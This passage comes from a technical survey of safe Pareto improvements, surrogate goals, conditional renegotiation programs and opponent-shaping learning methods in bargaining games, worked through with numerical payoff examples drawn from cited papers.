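Part 1 of the assumption is strict enough that the accommodating program in the Scheduling Game violates it merely by matching exact text. Suppose player 1 plans to hold out for slot 1. With probability x it faces this accommodating program, and with probability y it faces a stubborn one that would renegotiate a mismatch to slot 3. Adding a renegotiation function raises player 1's payoff by 1 against the stubborn program but lowers it by 3 against the accommodating one, so player 1 should add it only if y is more than three times x. Player 2's designer could fix this by having the accommodating program look up the default inside a renegotiation program and respond to that default.

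### When counterparts see only a label

A counterpart could also deliberately penalise agents for being willing to use SPIs, but DiGiovanni gives a reason to doubt that it would. Suppose an agent offers its fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder against SPI users. A counterpart that bargains harder then loses the fallback, which would have limited its losses from hard bargaining.

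The main objection, which DiGiovanni credits to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden, is that this reasoning assumes agents set their demands using detailed information about each other. An agent may prefer to use less information, because a program that detects exactly how stubborn a counterpart is and yields accordingly rewards stubbornness. The agent might instead look only at a coarse label, such as "uses SPIs", and base its demands on how agents with that label usually behave.

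The Scheduling Game can show how much harm such a label might do. Suppose player 2 sees only whether player 1 uses SPIs, and knows the share c of players in that group who give way and choose slot 2. The rest insist on slot 1. Without a fallback, player 2 earns 3c on average by insisting on slot 2 and 1 − c by conceding slot 1, so it insists when c is above 1/4. If 20% of players without the label give way and 40% of players with it do, player 2 concedes to the first group and insists against the second. A player 1 who always insists on slot 1 then gets 3 without the label and 0 with it.

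The threat of losing the fallback would not stop player 2 from staying out of the SPI. If it joined and conceded, as it does to unlabelled players, it would get 1 for certain, either at slot 1 or, after a mismatch, at slot 3. If it stays out and insists, it gets an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, because 40% of labelled players give way. If only 30% gave way, insisting would yield 0.9 and player 2 would rather join. DiGiovanni's argument holds here if SPI users are only a little more likely to concede than other players, and fails if they are much more likely to. Nobody has measured this for real agents, but it wouldn't be surprising if the cautious agents that adopt SPIs also tended to concede more.

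### Moral hazard

People with fire insurance may be less careful about fire, which economists call *moral hazard*. An SPI insures both sides against failed bargaining and may have the same effect, as when the fallback at slot 3 made holding out more attractive. A counterpart that anticipates this will want some assurance that joining won't cause the agent to demand more. DiGiovanni offers two ways to define that assurance:

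- Under *participation independence*, the agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had not joined the SPI.
- Under *foreknowledge independence*, the agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not join.

An agent can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would not join.

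Some invented payoffs show how an agent might come to behave like this. The pie is worth 100. A conflict leaves each side with 20, and the SPI replaces it with a milder conflict that leaves each with 35. Every counterpart accepts a demand for 50, and 70% would give way to a demand for 60. If the agent expects its counterpart to join, it expects 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 35 = 52.5 from demanding 60, so it does. If it knew that the counterpart would stay out, it would expect only 48 and would demand 50. But it has to fix its demand before it finds out, so the demand is 60 in either case. The counterpart's payoffs are then:

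| | Agent demands 50 | Agent demands 60, counterpart joins | Agent demands 60, counterpart stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterpart gives way to 60** | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| **Counterpart refuses 60** | 50 | 35 | 20 |

Once the agent has fixed its demand at 60, a counterpart can't lose by joining, and one that refuses the demand gains 15 by joining. DiGiovanni uses this to argue for participation independence, which means that a counterpart that joins is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had stayed out. But every counterpart would have got 50 if the agent had not been counting on its participation. A counterpart that refuses the demand and never meant to join loses the most, because it gets 20 instead of 50.

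Foreknowledge independence would rule this out. DiGiovanni thinks it has a practical merit for AI developers. If they give a system an SPI and keep its demands the same as they would have been without one, they at least don't make conflict more likely with systems that won't use SPIs. He finds it less clear why counterparts would insist on it, although some researchers in the area think it is important. In the example, refusing to join would benefit a counterpart only if it could announce its refusal before the agent set its demand. After that, refusing would just make any conflict worse.

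In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence holds automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program makes the same default demand whether or not its counterpart renegotiates. Foreknowledge independence isn't guaranteed, because a player who believes others will renegotiate may choose a bolder default. DiGiovanni is not confident that he will keep his current definitions of the two conditions.

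Threatener-neutrality, an older idea from work on surrogate goals, partly inspired foreknowledge independence. Baumann (2019) discusses it in *Surrogate goals and private information*. It roughly means that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less profitable. He points out that this is hard to achieve while still drawing threats away from the original goal, because each side is uncertain about the other. For example, a threatener may know how much its reputation would suffer if it carried out a ridiculous-looking threat against a pile of waste paper, while the target can only guess. If the target underestimates that damage, the threatener will go on threatening the factory. If the target makes the waste paper a more tempting object of threats to be on the safe side, threats become more profitable for other threateners.

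Foreknowledge independence might also determine the order in which an agent makes its choices. Suppose a company first adopts a surrogate goal and then leaves the bargaining to an AI system with that goal. The system has something to lose from threats against the goal, so it has a reason not to demand too much. If the company instead fixes the demands first, knowing that a later surrogate goal will absorb any threats, it has nothing to lose and may demand more. Oesterheld, whom DiGiovanni quotes, raises the same worry about a person who plans to hand over to such a system in 20 years and, because of that plan, makes many other decisions differently before then.

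### Agreeing on one improvement

The remaining risk is that the parties choose different SPIs, which Oesterheld and Conitzer called the SPI selection problem. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of two parties who would both rather settle a territorial dispute by lottery than by war. One will accept only a lottery whose odds match each side's chance of winning the war, and the other will accept only even odds, so they fight unless one of them changes its position.

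DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution based on what they call, following the economist Matthew Rabin, the *Pareto meet minimum*. It consists of each player's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes of the base game. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meeting at slot 1 (payoffs 3, 1), meeting at slot 2 (1, 3), and lotteries between the two. Slot 3 is not efficient, because slot 1 gives player 2 the same payoff and player 1 a higher one. Player 1's lowest efficient payoff is 1, at slot 2, and player 2's is 1, at slot 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), which the players can reach by meeting at slot 3.

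A player who gets this payoff does as well as if it had given in completely. How much this guarantee helps depends on how bad conflict is. In Chicken, the Pareto meet minimum is −1 for each driver, much better than the −5 of a crash. In the pie example, one efficient outcome gives everything to the agent and another gives everything to the counterpart, so the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for each. A guarantee of 0 doesn't help them, because each already gets 20 from conflict. Macé and colleagues have in mind catastrophes such as mutual annihilation, where each side would rather yield to any demand than let the catastrophe happen.

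### How the programs reach agreement

Instead of naming a single improvement, each player can name a whole set of improvements it would accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues call their procedure *conditional set-valued renegotiation*. When two programs of this kind meet, it runs as follows:

1. Both programs work out the default outcome.
2. Each announces a set of outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the default. A program can make its own set depend on the rule by which the counterpart chooses its set.
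3. The outcomes that appear in both sets form the *agreement set*. If there are none, the programs play the default outcome.
4. Otherwise, a *selection function* that both programs share picks an outcome from the agreement set, and never one that another outcome in the set improves on.

Suppose the default outcome in the Scheduling Game is a mismatch, worth 0 to each player. Player 1 wants slot 1 and accepts any outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3, which lotteries between slots 1 and 3 provide. Player 2 likewise accepts any outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 3. Although neither offers the other more than the minimum, the two sets share one outcome, the meeting at slot 3. If player 2 also accepted slot 1, the agreement set would contain slots 1 and 3, and the selection function would pick slot 1, which is better for player 1 and no worse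 for player 2. Player 1 can therefore secure a payoff of 1 without giving up its chance of 3.

It couldn't safely offer player 2 a fallback worth 1.5, because slot 1 gives player 2 only 1. Player 2 would have a reason to leave slot 1 out of its set and try to get the fallback instead.

The sets have to be conditional because an offer that helps player 1 against one counterpart can hurt it against another. Suppose that against one version of player 2, player 1 would get an outcome worth 0.5 to itself and 1.5 to player 2. Player 1 can do better by adding an outcome worth 1 to itself and 1.5 to player 2, which this player 2 would accept. Against another version, player 1 would get an outcome worth 2 to itself and 1.2 to player 2. If that player 2 also accepts the added outcome, the selection function may pick it, since neither outcome is better for both players, and player 1's payoff would fall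 from 2 to 1. With conditional sets, player 1 can add the outcome only against versions of player 2 where it helps.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players have little reason to fight over the shared selection function, because a player who dislikes one function can adjust its set to get the same result as under another. Players still have to agree on a function, much as they have to agree on a programming language.

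### The guarantee and its limit

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will want programs that secure the Pareto meet minimum. To build such a program, a player takes whichever program it was going to use and adds certain outcomes to its set. These outcomes give the player at least its own minimum. They give the counterpart no more than it would otherwise have got, or its own minimum if that is higher. The result requires several conditions:

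- The players know each other's payoffs, commit independently of one another, and can trust every program to do what its code prescribes.
- They can hold joint lotteries, so that the outcomes to be added exist.
- The selection function is *transitive*. If the agreement set gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice, the new choice is at least as good for everyone too.
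- Programs that don't renegotiate treat programs that do in the same way as they would treat their defaults.
- Each player is certain that its additions won't be punished. A counterpart may respond by adding outcomes of the same kind to its own set, but not by removing any.

If player 1 makes the addition and player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some, the agreement set grows only by outcomes that are at least as good for both players as what they would otherwise have reached, so a transitive selection function can't make player 1 worse off. The same is true for player 2, so neither player loses by making the addition. If both make it, their sets overlap, as they did at slot 3, and each player gets at least its minimum, though the players still have to break ties in favour of the larger set. Rabin had already found the same bound for players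 who know each other's strategies. Here it holds even if the players are badly mistaken about each other, provided that their beliefs meet the conditions.

These conditions alone cannot guarantee both players a higher payoff. Suppose each player in the Scheduling Game is confident that the other will settle for 1.1, and so refuses any outcome that gives the other more. The best outcome both will accept is a lottery that gives each 1.1, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have given each an average of 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that further rounds of renegotiation don't help, even if every round has to improve on the last. For example, each player could raise its offer by 0.01 in each of ten rounds and still finish at 1.1. Their proof shows only that such beliefs are possible, and luckier or more generous players could do much better.

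### A flaw in the fallback offer

The assumption that nobody will punish the addition has proved hard to defend for the programs in the paper. The extended program offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses this type of renegotiation, however aggressively, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with this objection.

Suppose player 1 is willing to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each player. Player 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that player 1 would also settle for slot 2 if player 2 refused everything that gave player 1 more than 1. Without a fallback, player 2 expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from taking this hard line, so it prefers the coin toss. If player 1 adds the fallback at slot 3, player 2 expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 from the hard line. Player 2 then does best to submit a program that accepts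 the coin toss from players who don't offer a fallback and takes the hard line against players who do. Player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1 because it offered the fallback.

This gives player 1 a good reason to doubt the proof's assumption that there will be no punishment, though the proof itself remains valid. The proposed repair is for player 1 to make the fallback conditional as well, withholding it from any counterpart that becomes more aggressive because of it. Player 2's hard line would then earn 1.8 again, less than the coin toss. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

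Even a sound repair may not remove moral hazard. If player 2's designer expects the fallback, they can submit a program that takes the hard line against everyone. That program doesn't become more aggressive in response to the offer, so it still receives the fallback. Player 2 would be violating foreknowledge independence. This is hard to detect by reading the program because the violation depends on why the designer chose it.

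### Sharing the risk with an outsider

Token games are another way around disagreements about what would happen by default. In these games, players promise to act on the result of otherwise meaningless moves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend the original idea by letting players destroy some of their own payoff, make transfers to each other, and make transfers to or from an outside party, as in an insurance contract. They report that their methods substantially outperform earlier ones in their experiments.

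Insurance can help even in the Scheduling Game, where ordinary token games can't. Suppose payoffs are in money. If the token moves match at slot 1 or slot 2, the players meet there, and an insurer pays 1 to the player who did not get its preferred slot. If the tokens match at slot 3, the players toss a coin between slots 1 and 2. They also toss a coin if the tokens don't match, but then each pays the insurer 0.5. The average payoffs are:

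| Token result | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both slot 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Both slot 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Both slot 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No match | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 1.5, so the incentives keep the same structure, and no result is worse for either player. But the insurer pays out 1 when the tokens match at slot 1 or slot 2 and takes in 1 when they don't match, so it breaks even only if mismatches are at least as common as those matches. The insurer therefore needs a forecast, although the players no longer need to agree on one.

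### The order of commitments

The guarantee described above applies to agents that commit independently. According to Macé and colleagues, this requires each agent either to believe that its own commitment is negligible evidence about what the others will commit to, or to ignore such evidence when it chooses. Two copies of the same AI model could easily fail to meet this condition, because a copy that decides to hold out has reason to expect the other to hold out as well. This need not make SPIs less attractive, since a copy that decides to renegotiate also has reason to expect the other to renegotiate, but the existing proofs don't cover the case.

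They don't cover agents that commit one after the other either. An agent that announces its commitment first may influence what its counterpart commits to, and the second agent can adapt its default to the commitment it has seen. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work, the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, though he wants to check this more carefully. He also raises the more speculative possibility that advanced systems could respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

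### Verifying what an agent would have done

To check participation independence, a counterpart has to know what the agent would have demanded if the counterpart had not participated. The counterpart can read a renegotiation program's default, but a system that learned its behaviour from data may have no separate default, and its developer's claim about what it would have done is weak evidence. If the counterpart can't verify what the agent would have demanded, either side may worry that the other has raised its demands to exploit the SPI.

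DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty. A developer could give an AI system a surrogate goal and delegate all the bargaining to it. Counterparts would then only have to verify that the system has the goal, and could infer that it has no reason to bargain recklessly. It is unclear whether this would work, because verifying a goal in a learned system may be no easier than verifying its default, and the developer would have to hand over the bargaining before making other commitments.

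### The justification gap

Oesterheld has raised a different objection, which DiGiovanni calls the *justification gap*. An SPI in Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework is better for everyone than having the representatives play the original game, but a player may have other options that it prefers to both.

Take the Demand Game, in which two countries' commissions decide whether to claim a desert. Suppose country 1 thinks there is a 5% chance that country 2's commission will demand it, and that its own commission will demand it half the time. Country 1's options are then:

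| Country 1's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Let the commissions play the original game | 1.30 |
| Agree to the SPI, so that a clash is harmless | 1.45 |
| Order its own commission always to demand the desert, armed | 1.65 |

The SPI is necessarily better than the default. But if country 2's commission would keep playing as before, country 1 does even better by taking the decision away from its own commission. Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments don't face this choice, because they can't assign probabilities to what the commissions will do. A parliament that can assign them has no obvious reason to treat the original game as the only alternative to the SPI.

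DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap with SPIs that need no privileged default, because they improve on whatever programs the players might have chosen. If country 1 prefers always to demand the desert, that becomes its default, and renegotiation replaces any resulting war with an outcome better for both sides. Oesterheld discusses another remedy, in which an agent adopts the SPI first and makes its other commitments afterwards. Either way, a counterpart still has to consider whether the prospect of an SPI has changed the default it faces.

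### Losing the option

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he doesn't consider it overwhelmingly likely. Early systems and the people who run them could remove the option by mistake.

Early decisions could leave safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) possible but remove the incentive to agree to them. A developer that fixes its system's demands before considering surrogate goals might find that no counterpart trusts a surrogate goal adopted later. If SPIs are harder to agree on once one side has moved, a developer that waits too long could also lose its chance to agree to one. But an agent that commits early to a badly designed SPI may be stuck with it, so the unresolved questions about the order of commitments and how to verify them affect both when an agent should commit and whether it should.

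They could also make SPIs impossible to carry out, for instance through a hasty commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation, or through a strict ban on changes to a system's values. DiGiovanni proposes an exception to such a ban that applies only if the change is a surrogate goal and the system can't reach any human to ask. He hopes to compile a checklist of similar risks that developers could easily consult. A checklist would do little to slow a general race to commit, so it may not help much if that race is the main danger. He also warns that attempts to keep SPIs possible could have large and harmful side effects, which is one reason his agenda focuses on clear-cut mistakes and doesn't try to change how AI systems bargain in general.

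## Agents that learn to commit and to anticipate responses

An agent that cannot read its counterpart's program can play against it many times to estimate how it responds. Most systems that do this use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives payoffs and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. But when two such programs learn against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they usually end up defecting.

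Suppose the agent cooperates with probability x and the counterpart with probability y. An *independent learner* treats y as fixed and considers only how its payoff changes with x. For any fixed y, cooperating less raises the payoff, so the agent lowers x at each learning step. The counterpart does the same with y, and both probabilities fall to 0. In effect, each learner assumes that q equals r.

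This assumption is correct in a single round, because neither player can react to the other, but it can be a serious mistake in a repeated game. There, a player can make cooperation worthwhile for its counterpart by using *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's last move. However, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that independent learners starting from random settings learned to defect with high probability. A learner gains from cooperating only if its counterpart already rewards cooperation, and a counterpart that has just started learning usually doesn't.

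### Learning which joint plans to accept

One remedy is to give the learners a commitment device and let them find out how to use it. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, divide each round of a game into three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and either commits to the joint plan or rejects it.
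3. If every agent commits, the device carries out the proposed actions. If anyone rejects the plan, all the agents choose their actions freely.

Unlike Renou's commitments, these take effect only if the others also commit. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can safely accept a plan of mutual cooperation because it is not bound if its counterpart refuses. Nobody has to reveal a strategy or source code.

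The agent still needs a forecast to choose its proposal. Suppose the counterpart proposes to cooperate, and both will defect if they reach no agreement. If the counterpart accepts a proposal of cooperation with probability a and a proposal of defection with probability b, the agent's expected payoff is 2a from proposing cooperation and 3b from proposing defection. Proposing cooperation is better when a is more than 1.5 times b. An agent that assumed both proposals were equally likely to be accepted would propose to defect.

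Zhu and colleagues' method, *differentiable commitment learning* (DCL), accounts for this effect in each agent's update. An agent has separate policies for proposing, committing and acting, and adjusts all three to raise its own long-run payoff. When it adjusts its proposals, it estimates how a small change would alter every other agent's probability of committing, and how much it would itself gain or lose if the plan took effect. The agents have access to each other's actual policies in one version and use their own estimates of those policies in a decentralised version.

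Zhu and colleagues tested DCL in four kinds of game:

| Game | Without commitments | With DCL |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection) | Both defect, for a total of −4 | Both cooperate, for a total of −2 |
| Grid game: an agent gains 1 for each square it has advanced and loses 2 for each square the other has | Both advance | Both stay back and get 0 |
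| Repeated conflict: a lone exploiter gets 2 and the other gets −1, and otherwise both get 0 | Both get 0 | They take turns exploiting, for an average of 0.5 each |
| Public project that multiplies contributions by 1.5 and shares them among 2 to 10 agents | Nobody contributes | Most agents propose to contribute, and they accept over 99% of joint plans |

In the repeated conflict, no agreement about a single round can benefit both sides, so the agents learned to take turns only when Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once.

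The decentralised version also reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its behaviour fluctuated more before it got there. A mediator trained to maximise the agents' total payoff did best among the rival methods. A version of the mediator with added constraints settled on neither cooperation nor defection. Independent learners and agents that could offer each other payments soon ended in mutual defection. These results are averages over ten training runs.

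The comparison with independent learners is weak evidence about the learning method itself, because the device could account for most of the difference. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that defection is the only equilibrium for agents without some added mechanism. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium with the device. To steer agents away from it, they add an optional penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement. They argue that this is consistent with self-interest because agents can still reject any plan. However, the penalty makes an agent's training depend on losses to others, which a purely selfish designer might not want.

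A counterpart that always proposes defection can't exploit the trained agents, because they reject the plan and defect as well.

### Shaping how the counterpart learns

Agents without a shared device can influence a counterpart more slowly, by affecting what it learns from playing against them. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA).

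Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' behaviour, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the rate of change as θ₁ varies, and ∇₂ for the rate of change as θ₂ varies. An independent learner with step size δ updates its behaviour by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁.

A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the payoff it will get after the counterpart's next learning step. It assumes that the counterpart is an independent learner with step size η, which will therefore change θ₂ by η∇₂V₂. With a linear approximation, the update becomes

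θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The added term combines how much the agent gains from a change in its counterpart's behaviour with how much the agent can influence what the counterpart learns.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose the counterpart moves first and cooperates with probability y. The agent defects against a defector and returns cooperation with probability x. With the standard payoffs,

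V₁ = y(3 − x) and V₂ = y(3x − 1).

An independent learner notices only that raising x costs it y, so it gradually stops returning cooperation. The counterpart gains from cooperating only while x is above 1/3, so it then stops cooperating too. The LOLA agent also takes into account that a higher x strengthens the counterpart's incentive. If x and y are both 0.5, its update is proportional to −0.5 + 7.5η, so it becomes more willing to return cooperation whenever the counterpart's step size exceeds 1/15. (If both players move at once in a single round, the added term is zero, because cooperating costs the counterpart 1 whatever x is.)

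In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. They also found that an agent did better with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever of the two its counterpart used. In a grid game with a similar dilemma, LOLA agents learned to cooperate even when they had to infer the counterpart's policy from its behaviour.

LOLA's forecast can be wrong, however, because it covers only one learning step and treats the other agent as an independent learner, even when that agent also uses LOLA. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

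### Shaping with less information

Two later methods relax these requirements and don't have to calculate the counterpart's next update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes both. In M-FOS, an outer agent adjusts an inner agent's policy and learns from the long-run effect on the counterpart. SHAPER combines the two agents into a single network with a memory.

Another method, Advantage Alignment, changes how the agent evaluates its own actions. An action's *advantage* is how much better it does than the agent's average in the same situation. For two players, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) amounts to

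adjusted advantage = own advantage + βγ × (own past advantages) × (counterpart's advantage),

where β and γ are constants and older advantages count for less. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the update favours actions that help the counterpart, and if it has done worse, actions that hurt it. The agent therefore learns something like reciprocity, but it needs an estimate of what the counterpart gains from each action.

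Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used no special update rules. They trained sequence models, which choose each move based on everything that has happened so far, on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves. Over ten training runs, the agents converged to cooperation.

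Weis and colleagues trace this to a chain of three effects. Playing varied counterparts teaches an agent to identify a counterpart's strategy and adapt to it within a game. An agent that adapts is open to *extortion*, in which the counterpart makes cooperation worthwhile for the agent but keeps the larger share of the gains. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and continued training strengthens the tendency. Weis and colleagues reproduced each effect in separate experiments.

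Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or if Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing. Knowing more about the counterpart made cooperation less likely here, whereas greater transparency made it possible in the program games. An agent that knows its counterpart from the start doesn't need to learn to adapt during the game, so the counterpart has less opportunity to shape it.

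Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to produce the update rule itself. Their method, DUOS, rewards the rule for the agent's total payoff over a long series of matches. Once training is over, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and what it observes in play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it treats different counterparts very differently:

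- Against an independent learner, both sides begin by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the independent learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%.
- Against a copy of itself, DUOS reaches mutual cooperation, with both sides cooperating in 99.8% of the final rounds.

To check that DUOS was shaping the independent learner, Lee and colleagues replayed each series of matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation in the original series depended on how DUOS's policy changed from match to match.

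DUOS had the best average score of the four methods that played all five games in Lee and colleagues' tournament, but it did not win everywhere. In Chicken, it mostly crashed against M-FOS and SHAPER because neither side yielded. Lee and colleagues suspect that M-FOS and SHAPER had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against independent learners. In a more complex grid game, DUOS learned an ordinary update rule that did no shaping. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because their reproduction of it failed their checks, so its results may be sensitive to how researchers implement it.

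### A threshold for selfish learners

Shaping works through the counterpart's future learning. If the players' behaviour depends directly on each other's internal settings, even an independent learner can have an immediate reason to cooperate. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, adapt program equilibrium to such learners. Each player chooses a number, θ₁ or θ₂, between −5 and 5, and the players cooperate with probabilities

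p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and p₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number. If γ is 0, each player's behaviour depends only on its own.

Suppose both numbers start at 0, so both players cooperate half the time. If the agent raises its number by a small amount h, its own chance of cooperating rises by h/4 and the counterpart's by γh/4. With the standard payoffs, the agent loses 1 for each unit of its own cooperation and gains 3 for each unit of the counterpart's. Its payoff therefore changes by

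(3γ − 1)h/4,

which is positive when γ is above 1/3. A selfish learner then moves towards cooperation, and below 1/3 it moves towards defection. This is the familiar threshold for q − r, because γ is how much the counterpart's cooperation changes for each unit of change in the agent's own.

Todorov and colleagues' general formula gives the same answer. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection. The threshold is

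γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

which for the standard payoffs is (3 + 0 − 2 + 1)/(2 + 3 − 0 + 1) = 1/3. Todorov and colleagues used payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, for which the threshold is 3/7. They simulated learning in this and three other games, and behaviour switched close to the predicted threshold in each.

The threshold describes only which way learning first moves from the midpoint. With a coupling of 0.7, learners can reach full cooperation even though it isn't an equilibrium. Suppose both players have the standard payoffs and have settled on 5, so each gets almost exactly 2. If the agent switches to −5, it cooperates 18% of the time while the counterpart still cooperates 82%, and its payoff rises to about 2.27. A learner taking small steps would miss this deviation, which a designer searching all the options would find. At a coupling of 1.5, Todorov and colleagues found no profitable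 deviation in their version of the game.

The model also imposes the coupling on both players, so neither can stop responding to the other. When Todorov and colleagues let the agents learn the coupling too, agents that started with a coupling of 1.5 came to cooperate, but those that started with none did not do so reliably. The neural networks in the similarity experiments also needed preliminary training before they cooperated.

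### Best responses written as code

An agent whose behaviour depends on millions of parameters is hard for a counterpart to interpret, even if it reveals them all. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, therefore have a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write each player's policy as readable code. The model reads the counterpart's program and writes a program in response, then revises it using the payoffs and any error messages from a test run. The players then swap roles, and the model revises the counterpart's program.

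In three simple coordination games, the programs reached the best joint outcome almost at once. One of the games pays each player 11 for the best combination of actions and −30 for some mismatches, so careless experiments can lose many points. Results were much less stable in a grid world where two agents have to pick up food together. Average performance fell in the later stages, and Lin and colleagues' method kept the best pair of programs it had found, which came from the 16th step.

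In all these games the players want the same outcome, so nobody is tempted to defect. Writing best responses could easily fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unless the model began with a program that already rewards cooperation. The model also reads the counterpart's code only while writing its own program, and the finished program doesn't read that code when it runs. The program is therefore a reply to one known counterpart rather than a conditional commitment that could respond to others.

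### When accepting a commitment spreads

Agents can also learn by imitation. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) modelled 100 players who meet in pairs and tend to copy more successful strategies. Before each game, both players decide whether to accept a joint commitment to cooperate. It forms only if both accept, and each then gives up some payoff. Next, each player cooperates, defects or exits. A strategy specifies whether to accept, what to do if the commitment forms and what to do if it doesn't, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies.

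If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both defect, each gets 0. If either player exits, both get an exit payoff between 0 and 1. The commitment isn't binding.

The option to exit made players slightly more willing to accept the commitment over a wide range of commitment costs, except when the exit payoff was so high that playing was hardly worthwhile. But accepting did not lead to cooperation. Even a small cost reduced cooperation almost to zero, and players exited more often as the exit payoff rose.

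Song and Han then added a reward u for players who keep the commitment. A *strict* rule rewards only those who cooperate, while a *flexible* rule also rewards those who exit. With an exit payoff of 0.1, the strict rule shifted the population from defection to widespread cooperation at a reward of about 0.75. That reward is smaller than the gain of 1 that a committed player gets by defecting, probably because imitation in the model is noisy and many strategies compete at once. The most successful strategies accepted the commitment and cooperated only if it formed.

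A player must be more confident that its partner will cooperate under the flexible rule than under the strict one before cooperating is better than exiting. Suppose both players have accepted, and the partner will cooperate with probability z and otherwise defect. Cooperating earns 2z − 1 + u, before the cost of the commitment. Exiting earns the exit payoff e under the strict rule and e + u under the flexible one. Cooperating is therefore better when z exceeds (1 + e − u)/2 under the strict rule and (1 + e)/2 under the flexible one. With an exit payoff e of 0.1 and a reward u of 0.5, these thresholds are 0.3 and 0.55. Under the flexible rule, a cautious player can accept, collect the reward and leave, and its payoff doesn't depend on what its partner does.

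Song and Han's simulations fit this reasoning. As the exit payoff rose, strategies that accepted and then exited spread under the flexible rule, and conditional cooperators became less common. The flexible rule could still produce higher average payoffs when the exit payoff was high and the reward was small. When committing reduced payoffs more, the strict rule did better over a wider range of conditions.

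### What these settings leave untested

The learning agents had far more practice than most real parties would get. Lee and colleagues trained one version of DUOS on 256,000 simulated series of matches in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a version of M-FOS on about 2.8 million. A government or company that faces a particular counterpart once would have to train its agent against stand-ins. The forecast's accuracy would then depend on how closely the stand-ins resembled the real counterpart, and the crashes in Chicken suggest that a learned policy can fail badly against an unfamiliar one.

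Zhu and colleagues' device always carries out an accepted plan, so their agents never had to learn whether a device was genuine or how to deal with a partner that could tamper with one. Most of their games also have an obvious equal bargain, such as mutual cooperation or taking turns. An agent that learned to accept such plans might still deadlock with a counterpart that had learned to insist on a larger share.

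The independent learners also did nothing to protect themselves against shaping. The one that faced DUOS kept adapting even though this made it easier to exploit. A more capable counterpart might recognise the pattern and refuse to adapt, much as people reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game.

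## What language-model agents do with commitments

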